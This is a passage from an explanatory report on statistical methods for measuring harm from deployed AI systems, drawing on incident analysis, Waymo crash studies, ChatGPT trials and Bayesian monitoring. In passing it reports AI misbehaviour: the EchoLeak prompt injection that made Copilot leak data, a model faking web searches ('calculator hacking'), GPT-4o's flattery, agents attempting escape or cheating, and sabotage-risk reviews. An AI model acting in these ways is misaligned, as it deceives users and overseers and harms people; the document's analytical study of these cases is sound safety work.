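The complaint rate is between 19 and 24 per million, which is still useful. But if the same conversations were spread over 100 small companies that each had fewer than five complaints, the total could be anything from 0 to 400. Some systems add random noise to every total instead. An error of three either way is negligible in a count of 400,000 conversations, but it could turn a count of five complaints into two or eight.

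In Sentinel, an insurer can link a patient's prescriptions to their hospital stays before it returns any totals, because it pays for both. AI monitoring usually lacks this advantage, since the app's maker may have the conversation while a bank or hospital has the record of harm. Combining their separate totals would not show whether the same people appear in both, so using them to draw conclusions about individuals would risk the ecological fallacy.

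Privacy-preserving linkage can connect the individual records. The app's maker and the bank each convert a shared identifier, such as an email address, into a code using the same secret key. A third party without the key compares the codes and reports how many match. If the codes were made without a key, anyone with a list of email addresses could generate them and look people up.

This method loses accuracy because even a small difference between two entries produces completely different codes. If the organisations had no shared identifier and encoded the model version, date and country together, all three would have to agree exactly. With the probabilities used earlier, that happens for 95% × 90% × 98%, or 84%, of true matches, so the method would miss 16%. It would also accept every pair that agreed by chance. Other techniques give similar entries similar codes, so a misspelt name can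 still match, but they produce more false matches, and an attacker may be able to recognise common names from how often their codes occur.

If the method misses 16% of matches for every product, the harm rates are all too low by the same proportion and comparisons between products still hold. But it may miss a larger share for some products than for others. An app that doesn't verify email addresses will record more of them incorrectly, so fewer of its users will match the bank's records and the app will look safer than it is. To measure how many matches the method misses for each app, the organisations can ask a sample of its users for permission to compare their records openly. If the coded method finds 84% of the true matches in that sample, 42 coded matches that remain after the analyst removes the false ones imply about 50 real matches.

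## Testing whether the AI system caused the harm

A chatbot log can show that a person used the chatbot before dying, but coincidence alone would produce many such cases. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) gives a US rate of 14.4 suicides per 100,000 people in 2024. At that rate, among 100 million US users of a chatbot, about 14,400 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on their risk. If each of those 14,400 people used it on one random day a week, around 2,000 would have used it on the day they died.

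The expected number depends on who the users are. The rate was 23.2 for men and 5.7 for women, so if 60% of the users were men, the expected number would rise to about 16,200. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives a lower national rate of 13.7 because it adjusts for age. Age-adjusted rates are useful for comparing populations, but calculating the expected number of deaths requires the crude rate.

A normal death toll doesn't show that the chatbot caused no deaths either. If it caused 144 extra deaths a year, a total of 14,400 would rise by 1%. Chance alone can move that total by about 235 in either direction, so nobody would notice the increase.

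A system caused a harm if the harm would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without it. Nobody can observe the same person with and without the system, so analysts have to compare the case with something else. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest as evidence of harm to people.

| Design | What the analyst compares | What the records must contain |
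|---|---|---|
| Case investigation | The event and a re-run with one factor changed | Full log, exact version, history of changes |
| Disproportionate reporting | One product's reports and those on other products | Product and type of harm; no usage data |
| Before and after an update | Harm rates under two versions | Time of the update, date of each event, exposure in both periods |
| Unexposed group | Users and similar non-users | Harm and exposure for both groups, counted the same way |
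| Randomised trial | Groups formed by chance | Assigned group, use and outcome for every participant |

### Investigating a single case

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors include the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools). Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act. The term doesn't imply that an agent has a human-like mind. System and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the harm.

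Each group requires different evidence. User prompts and web pages can reveal a contextual factor, and a list of recent changes can reveal a system factor. The model's written reasoning and its actions help with all three groups, although the reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

The paper applies this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' email. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The email was a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to filter it was a system factor. Public information doesn't show whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the logs and the model's reasoning to determine this and to judge whether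 Microsoft's fix was adequate.

An investigator with access to the same version of the system can also re-run the event with one factor changed. If an agent leaked data in 40 of 100 runs with the hidden text and in none of 100 runs without it, the text almost certainly caused the leaks. Investigators can't re-run a person's life, so after a suicide they might establish that a chatbot encouraged the person and which update made it do so, but not that the person would otherwise have lived.

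Investigators who can't get logs have to work from published accounts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and cites work by Mylius that used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. Causes inferred this way are hypotheses that still need testing.

### Disproportionate reporting

Drug regulators look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of the reports on one medicine. The same calculation works for AI products, as in this invented example.

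| | Reports naming the harm | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other products | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |

The harm appears in 10% of the reports on Product A and 1.02% of the reports on other products, a ratio of 9.8. If the harm were as common in reports on Product A as in reports on other products, Product A would have about 2 such reports instead of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 6 to 15, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

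Publicity is a more likely explanation. Suppose Product A is ordinary and would normally have 2 reports of the harm and 180 other reports, a ratio of 1.1. A newspaper then describes one victim, and users who suffered the same harm become ten times as likely to report it. The 2 reports become 20, and the ratio rises to 9.8, although the product is no more dangerous than before.

The ratio can also hide a real problem. If users of Product A filed another 800 complaints about billing, the harm would make up only 2% of its reports and the ratio would fall to about 2.

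To check whether publicity inflated the ratio, the analyst can recalculate it using only reports from before the first news story. This is difficult with AIID and AIM because most of their entries exist only because of news coverage. Complaints to companies or regulators are a better source, though even there a high ratio only justifies investigating further and doesn't measure risk.

### Before and after a model update

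On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Such updates are useful to analysts because the model changes overnight while its users stay mostly the same. If harm per conversation jumps on that date, differences between users are unlikely to be the cause.

The jump would not show which part of the update was responsible. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes had looked beneficial individually but may together have made the model flatter users. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to test versions of the model that each contain only some of the changes.

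Something else may also have happened at the same time, such as the start of the school holidays. A similar product that did not change can show how large that effect was. In this invented example, complaints rise for both products:

| Complaints per million conversations | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated chatbot | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot without an update | 20 | 26 | × 1.3 |

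If complaints about the first chatbot would also have risen by 30% without the update, the update raised them by about 15% (1.5 / 1.3 ≈ 1.15), not 50%. The analyst should check that the two products' complaint rates moved together in earlier months.

Updates meant to fix a problem need to be interpreted with more caution. Companies tend to release them after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better even without the update. An improvement after an emergency fix is therefore weaker evidence that the AI system caused the harm than a deterioration after a routine update.

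### Waymo and human drivers

People who use an AI system usually differ from people who don't. For example, those who discuss suicide with a chatbot were probably at higher risk before the conversation began. A comparison with an unexposed group is convincing only if the analyst can account for these differences.

Self-driving cars offer the best-developed comparison of this kind. The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is part of Waymo's own safety research. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, and compares them with human crash rates based on police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the same places, road types and vehicle types. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbag deployments or suspected serious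 injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87–99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

An independent preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), points in the same direction. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body. It counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

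The main disagreements are about what makes a fair benchmark. One problem is that companies have had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues read the account of each self-driving crash and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police for only 22% of them. This judgement is subjective, but the 68% difference would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded about 136 driverless Waymo crashes.

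Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Its figures up to December 2025 show 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.90 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.65 and the reduction about 73%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for crashes in which an airbag opened, and its own rate for those crashes is 83% lower. The adjustment therefore can't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

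Adjusting for where the cars drive affects the comparison with human drivers more in some cities than in others. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used an average for the whole urban area. Denser areas generally have more crashes. Neither comparison accounts for the time of day.

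Critics also object to comparing Waymo with all drivers, including those who are drunk or tired. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this objection in its headline. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that included a stricter comparison. The study found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all human-driven vehicles, and 90% fewer than for the latest models with modern safety features. The stricter comparison accounts for newer cars, but it doesn't show how Waymo would compare with sober drivers.

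Another mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. According to Waymo's methodology, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company's rate counts its own vehicles in crashes, so comparing it with the crash rate of 1.9 would make the company look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

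Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the more serious crashes of driverless and human-driven cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. For driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. That part of the gap is not evidence of better driving, though a city counting injuries can still treat it as a real benefit.

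Jang's study doesn't need mileage data because it compares the mix of crashes, much as disproportionate reporting compares the mix of complaints. It could therefore include companies that don't publish their mileage, but it can't show whether their cars crash more often than human drivers do. It found that for every 100 serious rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car, there were about 12 in which a self-driving car hit the vehicle in front. Among human drivers, the two numbers were equal.

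Self-driving cars could produce this pattern by braking abruptly, which would cause other drivers to hit them more often. Teoh and colleagues' mileage data are evidence against that explanation for Waymo, since other vehicles hit its cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars.

Waymo's cars very probably crash less often than the average human driver on the roads where they operate. Driving conditions alone could explain a difference of 68% only if human drivers faced conditions about three times as dangerous. The evidence doesn't cover motorways, which both studies excluded, or other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage data.

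### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Random assignment removes the need to find a similar comparison group, because chance spreads known and unknown differences across the groups. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined a randomised trial with an analysis of ordinary use.

To study ordinary use, the researchers ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and received 4,076 survey replies. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. A small group of users accounted for much of the emotional conversation. In a separate preliminary sample, most of the classifiers for emotional content flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. This difference alone does not show that voice makes people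 more emotional, though an analyst with only these records might conclude that it does.

The trial tested this by randomly assigning people to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants were to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. They concluded that people looking for emotional engagement tend to choose voice, which would explain the difference in ordinary use.

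*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the trial's full results. At equal levels of use, people in the voice groups ended up slightly less lonely than those in the text group, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These advantages shrank or disappeared among heavier users.

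Those results are less secure than random assignment would normally make them, because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. They randomly assigned which version people got, but not how long people used it. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so comparing people with equal use matches typical voice users with unusually keen text users. This can reintroduce the differences that random assignment was meant to remove. Comparing everyone in each group, regardless of use, would avoid this problem.

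The same limit applies to the finding that heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or a bad month may have made them both lonelier and more inclined to chat. The dropouts could also have biased the results, for example if people who felt worse were more likely to leave one group than another.

Participants on average became less lonely during the month but socialised less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues point out. The trial can therefore compare versions of ChatGPT, but can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

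Trials of this size also can't measure rare harms. At the national rate, we would expect about 0.01 suicides among 981 people in 28 days. Detecting a doubling of that rate with 80% probability would take about 160,000 people in each group for a year. It would also be unethical to expose people to a chatbot suspected of causing suicides. Companies could instead randomly assign users to one of two promising safeguards and measure something more common, such as how many users contact a helpline.

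### Harm caused and harm prevented

Net harm is the harm a system causes minus the harm it prevents. Waymo's rates imply about 121 injury crashes over 170.7 million miles, compared with about 666 if average human drivers had covered the same distance. Waymo puts the difference at 544. An incident database could include all 121 crashes but none of the 544 that didn't happen, because nobody knows when or where they would have happened.

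The figure of 544 also rests on the assumption that every Waymo mile replaced a mile of human driving. Some passengers might otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and the cars drive some miles empty. Even if those miles would otherwise have involved no crashes, Waymo would still prevent more injury crashes than it is involved in, as long as more than about 18% of its miles replaced average human driving (0.71 / 3.90).

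Nobody has a comparable estimate for chatbots. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots can reduce loneliness and may help prevent suicide. Someone who decides against suicide after talking to a chatbot is unlikely to appear in the news or file a complaint. If a chatbot caused 100 deaths and prevented 150, there would be 50 fewer deaths overall, but an incident record could show at most the 100 deaths it caused.

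Net harm is the right measure for deciding whether people would be better off without a product. It is a poor guide to which faults to fix, because the company in this example should still try to prevent the 100 deaths. It can also obscure who is harmed, for instance if the 100 are mostly teenagers and the 150 mostly adults. A company that claims its product prevents harm needs the same kind of comparison group as a critic who claims the product causes harm.

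### Acting before the cause is certain

Waiting for proof can cost lives, so the decision to act depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. Action is justified when

probability that the system is the cause × harm the action would then prevent > harm the action would do

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an update is causing 50 serious injuries a month. Withdrawing it would prevent 10 injuries a month on average. If returning to the older version would lead to 4 injuries a month because it gives worse medical advice, the company should still withdraw the update. The same is true at any probability above 8%, because 8% of 50 is 4.

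Steps that are easy to carry out and reverse need less evidence. Complaints that stand out in a disproportionality analysis may be enough to justify reviewing conversations or adding a warning, but withdrawing a product that many people rely on should require more evidence. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, without knowing exactly which changes had caused the problem. A demonstration that an attack works is enough to justify repairing a security flaw like EchoLeak before anyone is harmed.

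Withdrawing a model early can make it harder to establish later whether the model caused the harm. The company should therefore keep a copy of the withdrawn version and the relevant logs, so that investigators can re-run the events. If the suspected harm is mild, the company could first withdraw that version from a random half of users and compare the two groups.

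## Updating a risk assessment as records arrive

A company deciding whether to withdraw a model has one week's evidence, and more records arrive the next week. Before release, the company can estimate how often each kind of harm will occur. As records arrive, the company can compare this estimate with what happens, revise it, and act if the revised estimate crosses a threshold the company chose in advance.

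O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed an early version of this cycle, based on how security teams respond to computer intrusions. The developer lists possible threats and sets triggers for action, monitors the model, restricts it if necessary, and afterwards repairs it and reviews what went wrong. The developer also uses monitoring data to update the list of threats. The restrictions range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down, with intermediate options such as limiting how often people call the model, filtering its outputs, removing features and banning high-stakes uses.

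In one scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on requests after a long period of safe use. Agents built on the model now work much better, and journalists find that some of them are helping to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back a limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. The model never changed, so testing it again before release would probably not have revealed the problem. This approach covers only models whose developer controls access, because nobody can enforce such restrictions on published weights.

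### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

OpenAI now forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by replaying old conversations with it. OpenAI announced the approach in June in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts included an improvement to the method made after the model's release.

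The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. For the types of prohibited content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests using those prompts.

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

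The simulation did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, which assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Its advantage was in the categories that changed most, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11. An analyst should therefore publish the "no change" forecast next to any more elaborate one, so that readers can see whether the extra work improved accuracy.

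Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public conversations. When WildChat replaced private data, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the simulation picked the better of two models 64% of the time. OpenAI presents this as a way for independent researchers to evaluate models without private logs. All of these forecasts are of rates of misbehaviour, as judged by another OpenAI model from a single reply, not rates of harm.

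Forecasts are also hard to check against observed rates, because those rates vary while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. One bad week after a launch is therefore weak evidence against the new model. Changes to a model's standing instructions may explain part of the variation.

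### Revising the harm rate

Bayesian updating combines a forecast with new records, weighting each by how much evidence it contains. The analyst describes the forecast as a probability distribution, called the prior, and uses the records to revise it into a new distribution, called the posterior.

Suppose a company expects 2 harms per million uses. A Gamma distribution is a convenient prior for a rate because its two parameters work like past data. Gamma(2, 1) has the same weight as 2 harms observed in 1 million uses. Its mean is 2 / 1 = 2 per million, and its 95% range is wide, from 0.2 to 5.6. If harms occur independently, updating takes two additions:

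new first parameter = old first parameter + number of reports

new second parameter = old second parameter + reporting probability × millions of uses

Nine reports then arrive from 3 million uses. If every harmful event gets reported, the posterior is Gamma(11, 4), with a mean of 11 / 4 = 2.75 per million. If only half get reported, the 3 million uses provide as much information as 1.5 million fully reported ones, so the posterior is Gamma(11, 2.5), with a mean of 4.4 per million.

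The table shows what happens if reports keep arriving at the same pace until there are ten times as many.

| Reports | Uses | Mean if all events are reported (95% range) | Mean if half are reported (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 2.0 (0.2–5.6) | 2.0 (0.2–5.6) |
| 9 | 3 million | 2.75 (1.4–4.6) | 4.4 (2.2–7.4) |
| 90 | 30 million | 2.97 (2.4–3.6) | 5.75 (4.6–7.0) |

Another 81 reports raise the full-reporting estimate by only 0.22, while changing the assumed reporting probability raises it by 1.65. No number of further reports at this pace would take the full-reporting estimate above 3. More data also makes the disagreement worse, since the two ranges overlap after nine reports but not after 90. Two analysts with different assumptions would then each be confident that the other was wrong.

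The reports can't establish which assumption is right, although the calculation can make it seem that they do. If an analyst starts by considering the two equally likely, nine reports raise the probability of full reporting to 74%. This increase comes from the prior, because the company expected about 2 harms per million uses and full reporting implies a rate closer to that. With a higher forecast, the same nine reports could have favoured half reporting. A survey of users, or a comparison with an independent list of events, would improve the estimate more than data from another 27 million uses.

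The assumed reporting rate also affects whether the forecast seems to have failed. If every incident is reported, the prior gives a 24% chance of nine or more reports from 3 million uses, so nine is unremarkable. If only half are reported, the chance is under 5%, and the company should look for what it left out of its forecast.

### Choosing thresholds in advance

A threshold should account for uncertainty as well as the average. For example, a company could decide before release that a rate above 4 harms per million is too high. It would investigate if the probability that the true rate exceeds 4 rises above 25%, and turn off the feature responsible if that probability rises above 50%. After the nine reports, the probability is 8% if all harms are reported and 58% if only half are. The company would do nothing in the first case and turn off the feature in the second.

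The company therefore also has to fix the reporting probability in advance, or at least the method for estimating it. Otherwise, it could stay below any threshold by deciding, after seeing the reports, that nearly all incidents must have been reported. The right threshold for each step depends on how much harm the step would prevent and how much it would cause, so a warning message can have a much lower threshold than a shutdown.

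Companies may also change the threshold itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects that when a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He argues that companies should honour thresholds even then, because people under pressure to release a product find reasons why a case shouldn't count. He would still let companies relax a rule on good evidence, but thinks this should be much harder to justify, especially when a decision is pending.

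### Repeated checks and false alarms

The more often a company checks its records, the more chances it has to raise a false alarm. If it tests each month's reports separately at the usual 5% significance level and the harm rate never changes, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Vaccine researchers have a standard solution. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network of health systems, checks for side effects as often as every week after a new vaccine comes into use. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues designed a test for this kind of monitoring, the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), and published it in 2011. At each check, the analyst compares the number of reports so far, *c*, with the number expected, *μ*:

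score = *μ* − *c* + *c* × ln(*c* / *μ*)

The score is zero if there are no more reports than expected. Otherwise, it measures how much better a raised rate fits the data than the expected rate does. The analyst raises an alarm when the score reaches a limit set high enough to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole monitoring period, however often the analyst checks.

If the company expects 2 reports per million uses and plans to monitor 5 million uses, it expects 10 reports in total, and the limit is about 3.47. After 3 million uses it expects 6 reports. If it has received 9, the score is 6 − 9 + 9 × ln(1.5), or 0.65, which is far below the limit. An alarm at that point would require 14 reports. Nine reports would have raised an alarm if they had all arrived within the first 1.6 million uses.

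Checking continuously makes the test somewhat less sensitive. At 5 million uses, the sequential test requires 20 reports to raise an alarm, while an analyst who waited and tested only once would need 16. For severe harms this loss of sensitivity is usually acceptable, because the sequential test could have raised the alarm months earlier.

The 5% guarantee depends on the expected number being right. If a news story doubles the share of users who report a harm, the test can raise an alarm about a product that hasn't changed. The guarantee also covers only one harm, so a company that monitors 20 kinds of misbehaviour this way should expect about one false alarm per monitoring period if nothing has changed.

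The Bayesian estimate needs no correction for repeated checks, because the same records give the same posterior however often the company checks them. But with a rule such as "turn off the feature when the probability passes 50%", each check is another chance of a false alarm. The company can estimate how often false alarms would occur by simulating a year of reports at an acceptable harm rate.

### Evidence from older versions

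A new version of a model starts with almost no records, so statisticians can include the old version's data with a weight between 0 and 1, an approach known as a power prior. Suppose the old version had 60 reports from 30 million uses, and the new one has 6 from its first million. With the same Gamma(2, 1) prior and full reporting, the estimate for the new version depends heavily on the weight.

| Weight of the old data | Calculation | Estimated harms per million |
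|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 + 60 + 6) / (1 + 30 + 1) | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | (2 + 6 + 6) / (1 + 3 + 1) | 2.8 |
| 0 | (2 + 6) / (1 + 1) | 4.0 |

If the old version's long record is given full weight, it almost hides the new version's bad start. Ignoring the old data avoids this but makes the estimate fluctuate for weeks after every release.

Of the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues tracked for GPT-5.4, 9 changed by less than a factor of 1.5 from the previous model and 11 changed by more. A single weight for all kinds of harm is therefore hard to justify. It would be better to estimate a weight for each harm from how much its rate changed in past updates.

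Companies make the same judgement in words. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) left out most evidence from after the release so that its argument could also apply to later models. It judged Opus 4.1 similar enough for the report to cover, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

In early 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals, partly because it resembled Opus 4.5. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disputes this step. After seeing non-public information about how the training had changed, METR concluded that Opus 4.5's behaviour could not provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It wanted evidence from past experiments that changes of this size had left a model's behaviour much the same. In the table's terms, METR was asking Anthropic to justify the weight it gave to evidence from Opus 4.5.

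### When no severe event has happened

There may be no reports of the worst harms. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent runs is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is 3. If 10 million runs produce no events, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10 million.

At a billion runs a year, a bound of 3 in 10 million would still allow 300 harmful events a year. The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed every event and that every run used the current model.

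| Assumptions about the 10 million runs | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| All events detected, same model throughout | 3 in 10 million |
| One event in ten detected | 3 in a million |
| Only the last million runs used the current model | 3 in a million |
| Both problems together | 3 in 100,000 |

Correlated failures weaken the bound further, because runs that share a weakness are not independent tests. Suppose the 10 million runs came from 10,000 groups of 1,000 agents, and each group shared a task, tools and a message board. If one agent's failure tends to spread to its group, the runs amount to only 10,000 independent tests, and the bound is 3 failures per 10,000 groups. In the Hugging Face attack, about 700 of 1,200 agents took part.

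Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that companies neglect the related risk that a model's unwanted behaviour will spread during use. Of the company reports it reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed this risk for a particular model.

Attackers break the bound's assumption that past runs are a fair sample of future ones. They search for a rare input that makes the model fail and then use it repeatedly, so a fault that appears once in 100 million ordinary conversations could appear in every conversation an attacker starts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that cybersecurity models built on past data quickly become obsolete as attackers adapt. Ten million incident-free runs recorded before an attack method becomes public are weak evidence about the risk in the week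 after.

Simulation before release has the same limits. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the failure rate for the uneven sampling. But even this won't find failures that arise from a new model's abilities if nobody could use those abilities in the old conversations.

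A Bayesian estimate from zero events also depends heavily on the prior. After 10 million runs without an event, the Gamma(2, 1) prior gives a mean of 0.18 events per million runs. A Gamma(0.5, 1) prior, which has a lower initial mean, gives 0.05. The records alone can't show which estimate is closer to the true rate.

### Near-misses as precursors

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has examined near-misses at nuclear power plants to estimate the risk of accidents that almost never happen. For each near-miss, analysts take a model of the plant, mark the parts that failed as failed, and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, allowing damage to the reactor core. If that probability is at least one in a million, the event counts as a precursor. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of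 the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The commission later put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

Adding up these probabilities gives the number of accidents that the near-misses would produce on average:

expected accidents = number of near-misses × average probability that one becomes an accident

Suppose 10 million agent runs include 200 escape attempts, all stopped by a firewall, and no severe harm. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through and causing severe harm, the expected number of severe events is 0.2. If the chance was 1 in 100, the expected number is 2, but the probability of seeing none is still about 14%. The blocked attempts help estimate the risk of severe harm only if somebody can estimate that chance, for instance by testing how often the firewall fails.

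This is much harder for AI than for reactors. Reactor engineers know which pumps and valves stand between a fault and an accident, and have decades of failure data on many of them. There is no comparable data on how often an agent that gets past one safeguard would get past the next. Collections also define near-misses differently, so the 200 in this example might be 50 or 1,000 in another collection.

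People who study accidents also disagree about whether minor events predict catastrophes. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that behind every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, is a common counterexample. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, and an independent panel found that BP had mistaken its declining rate of personal injuries for a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

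Near-misses can make people too confident. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several flights before Challenger broke up in 1986. Managers treated the safe returns as evidence that the damage was tolerable.

Near-misses probably predict a catastrophe if they share its causes. An agent breaking out of a test environment is evidence about loss of control, because a more serious loss of control would probably involve the same steps, but it is weak evidence about whether a terrorist could use a chatbot to design a pathogen. METR similarly treats examples of cheating and other mild misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 as only weak evidence of dangerous goals. But Anthropic's assessment had missed some of these examples, which suggested to METR that others might remain undetected.

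### Putting deployment data into causal risk models

A causal model sets out the steps that lead to a harm, so it can help assessors judge whether a near-miss shares the causes of a catastrophe. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts the method that engineers use for nuclear plants. Assessors search systematically for hazards, trace each one forwards to its effects and backwards to its causes, and record their reasoning and uncertainty in a workbook. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the core of this framework as qualitative and semi-quantitative, and proposes adding a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that influence it.

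The links matter because the steps toward a harm are rarely independent. In this invented example, 100 people a year try to get a chatbot's help with a cyberattack.

| | Attempts | Safeguards fail | Attacker carries out the attack | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 10 | 11% | 55% | 0.605 |
| Unskilled attackers | 90 | 1% | 5% | 0.045 |
| All, using averages | 100 | 2% | 10% | 0.2 |

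Multiplying the averages gives 0.2 attacks a year, or an 18% chance of at least one. Keeping the two groups separate gives 0.65 attacks a year, or a 48% chance. Although the averages are correct, multiplying them underestimates the risk because the people most likely to defeat the safeguards are also the most likely to follow through with an attack.

Each kind of record can update a different part of the network. Usage records and account investigations help to estimate the number of attempts, and behaviour records show how often safeguards fail. Suppose the 11% failure rate for skilled attackers carries the same weight as 100 observed attempts. If reviewers then examine 100 real attempts and find that 22 succeeded, the rate rises to (11 + 22) / 200, or 16.5%. The expected number of attacks rises to 0.95 a year, and the chance of at least one attack rises to 61%.

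Investigators can also use the network to infer what kind of attacker was behind an attack. If an attack happens and nobody knows who did it, the probability that the attacker was skilled is 0.605 / 0.65, or 93%, on the original figures. Investigators could use this to decide which accounts to examine first.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a network in this way to combine data with expert judgement into a yearly probability of at least one incident. A related paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), first estimates the harm from cyberattacks without AI and then how much AI adds. This baseline is useful because an incident count can include attacks that would have happened without AI.

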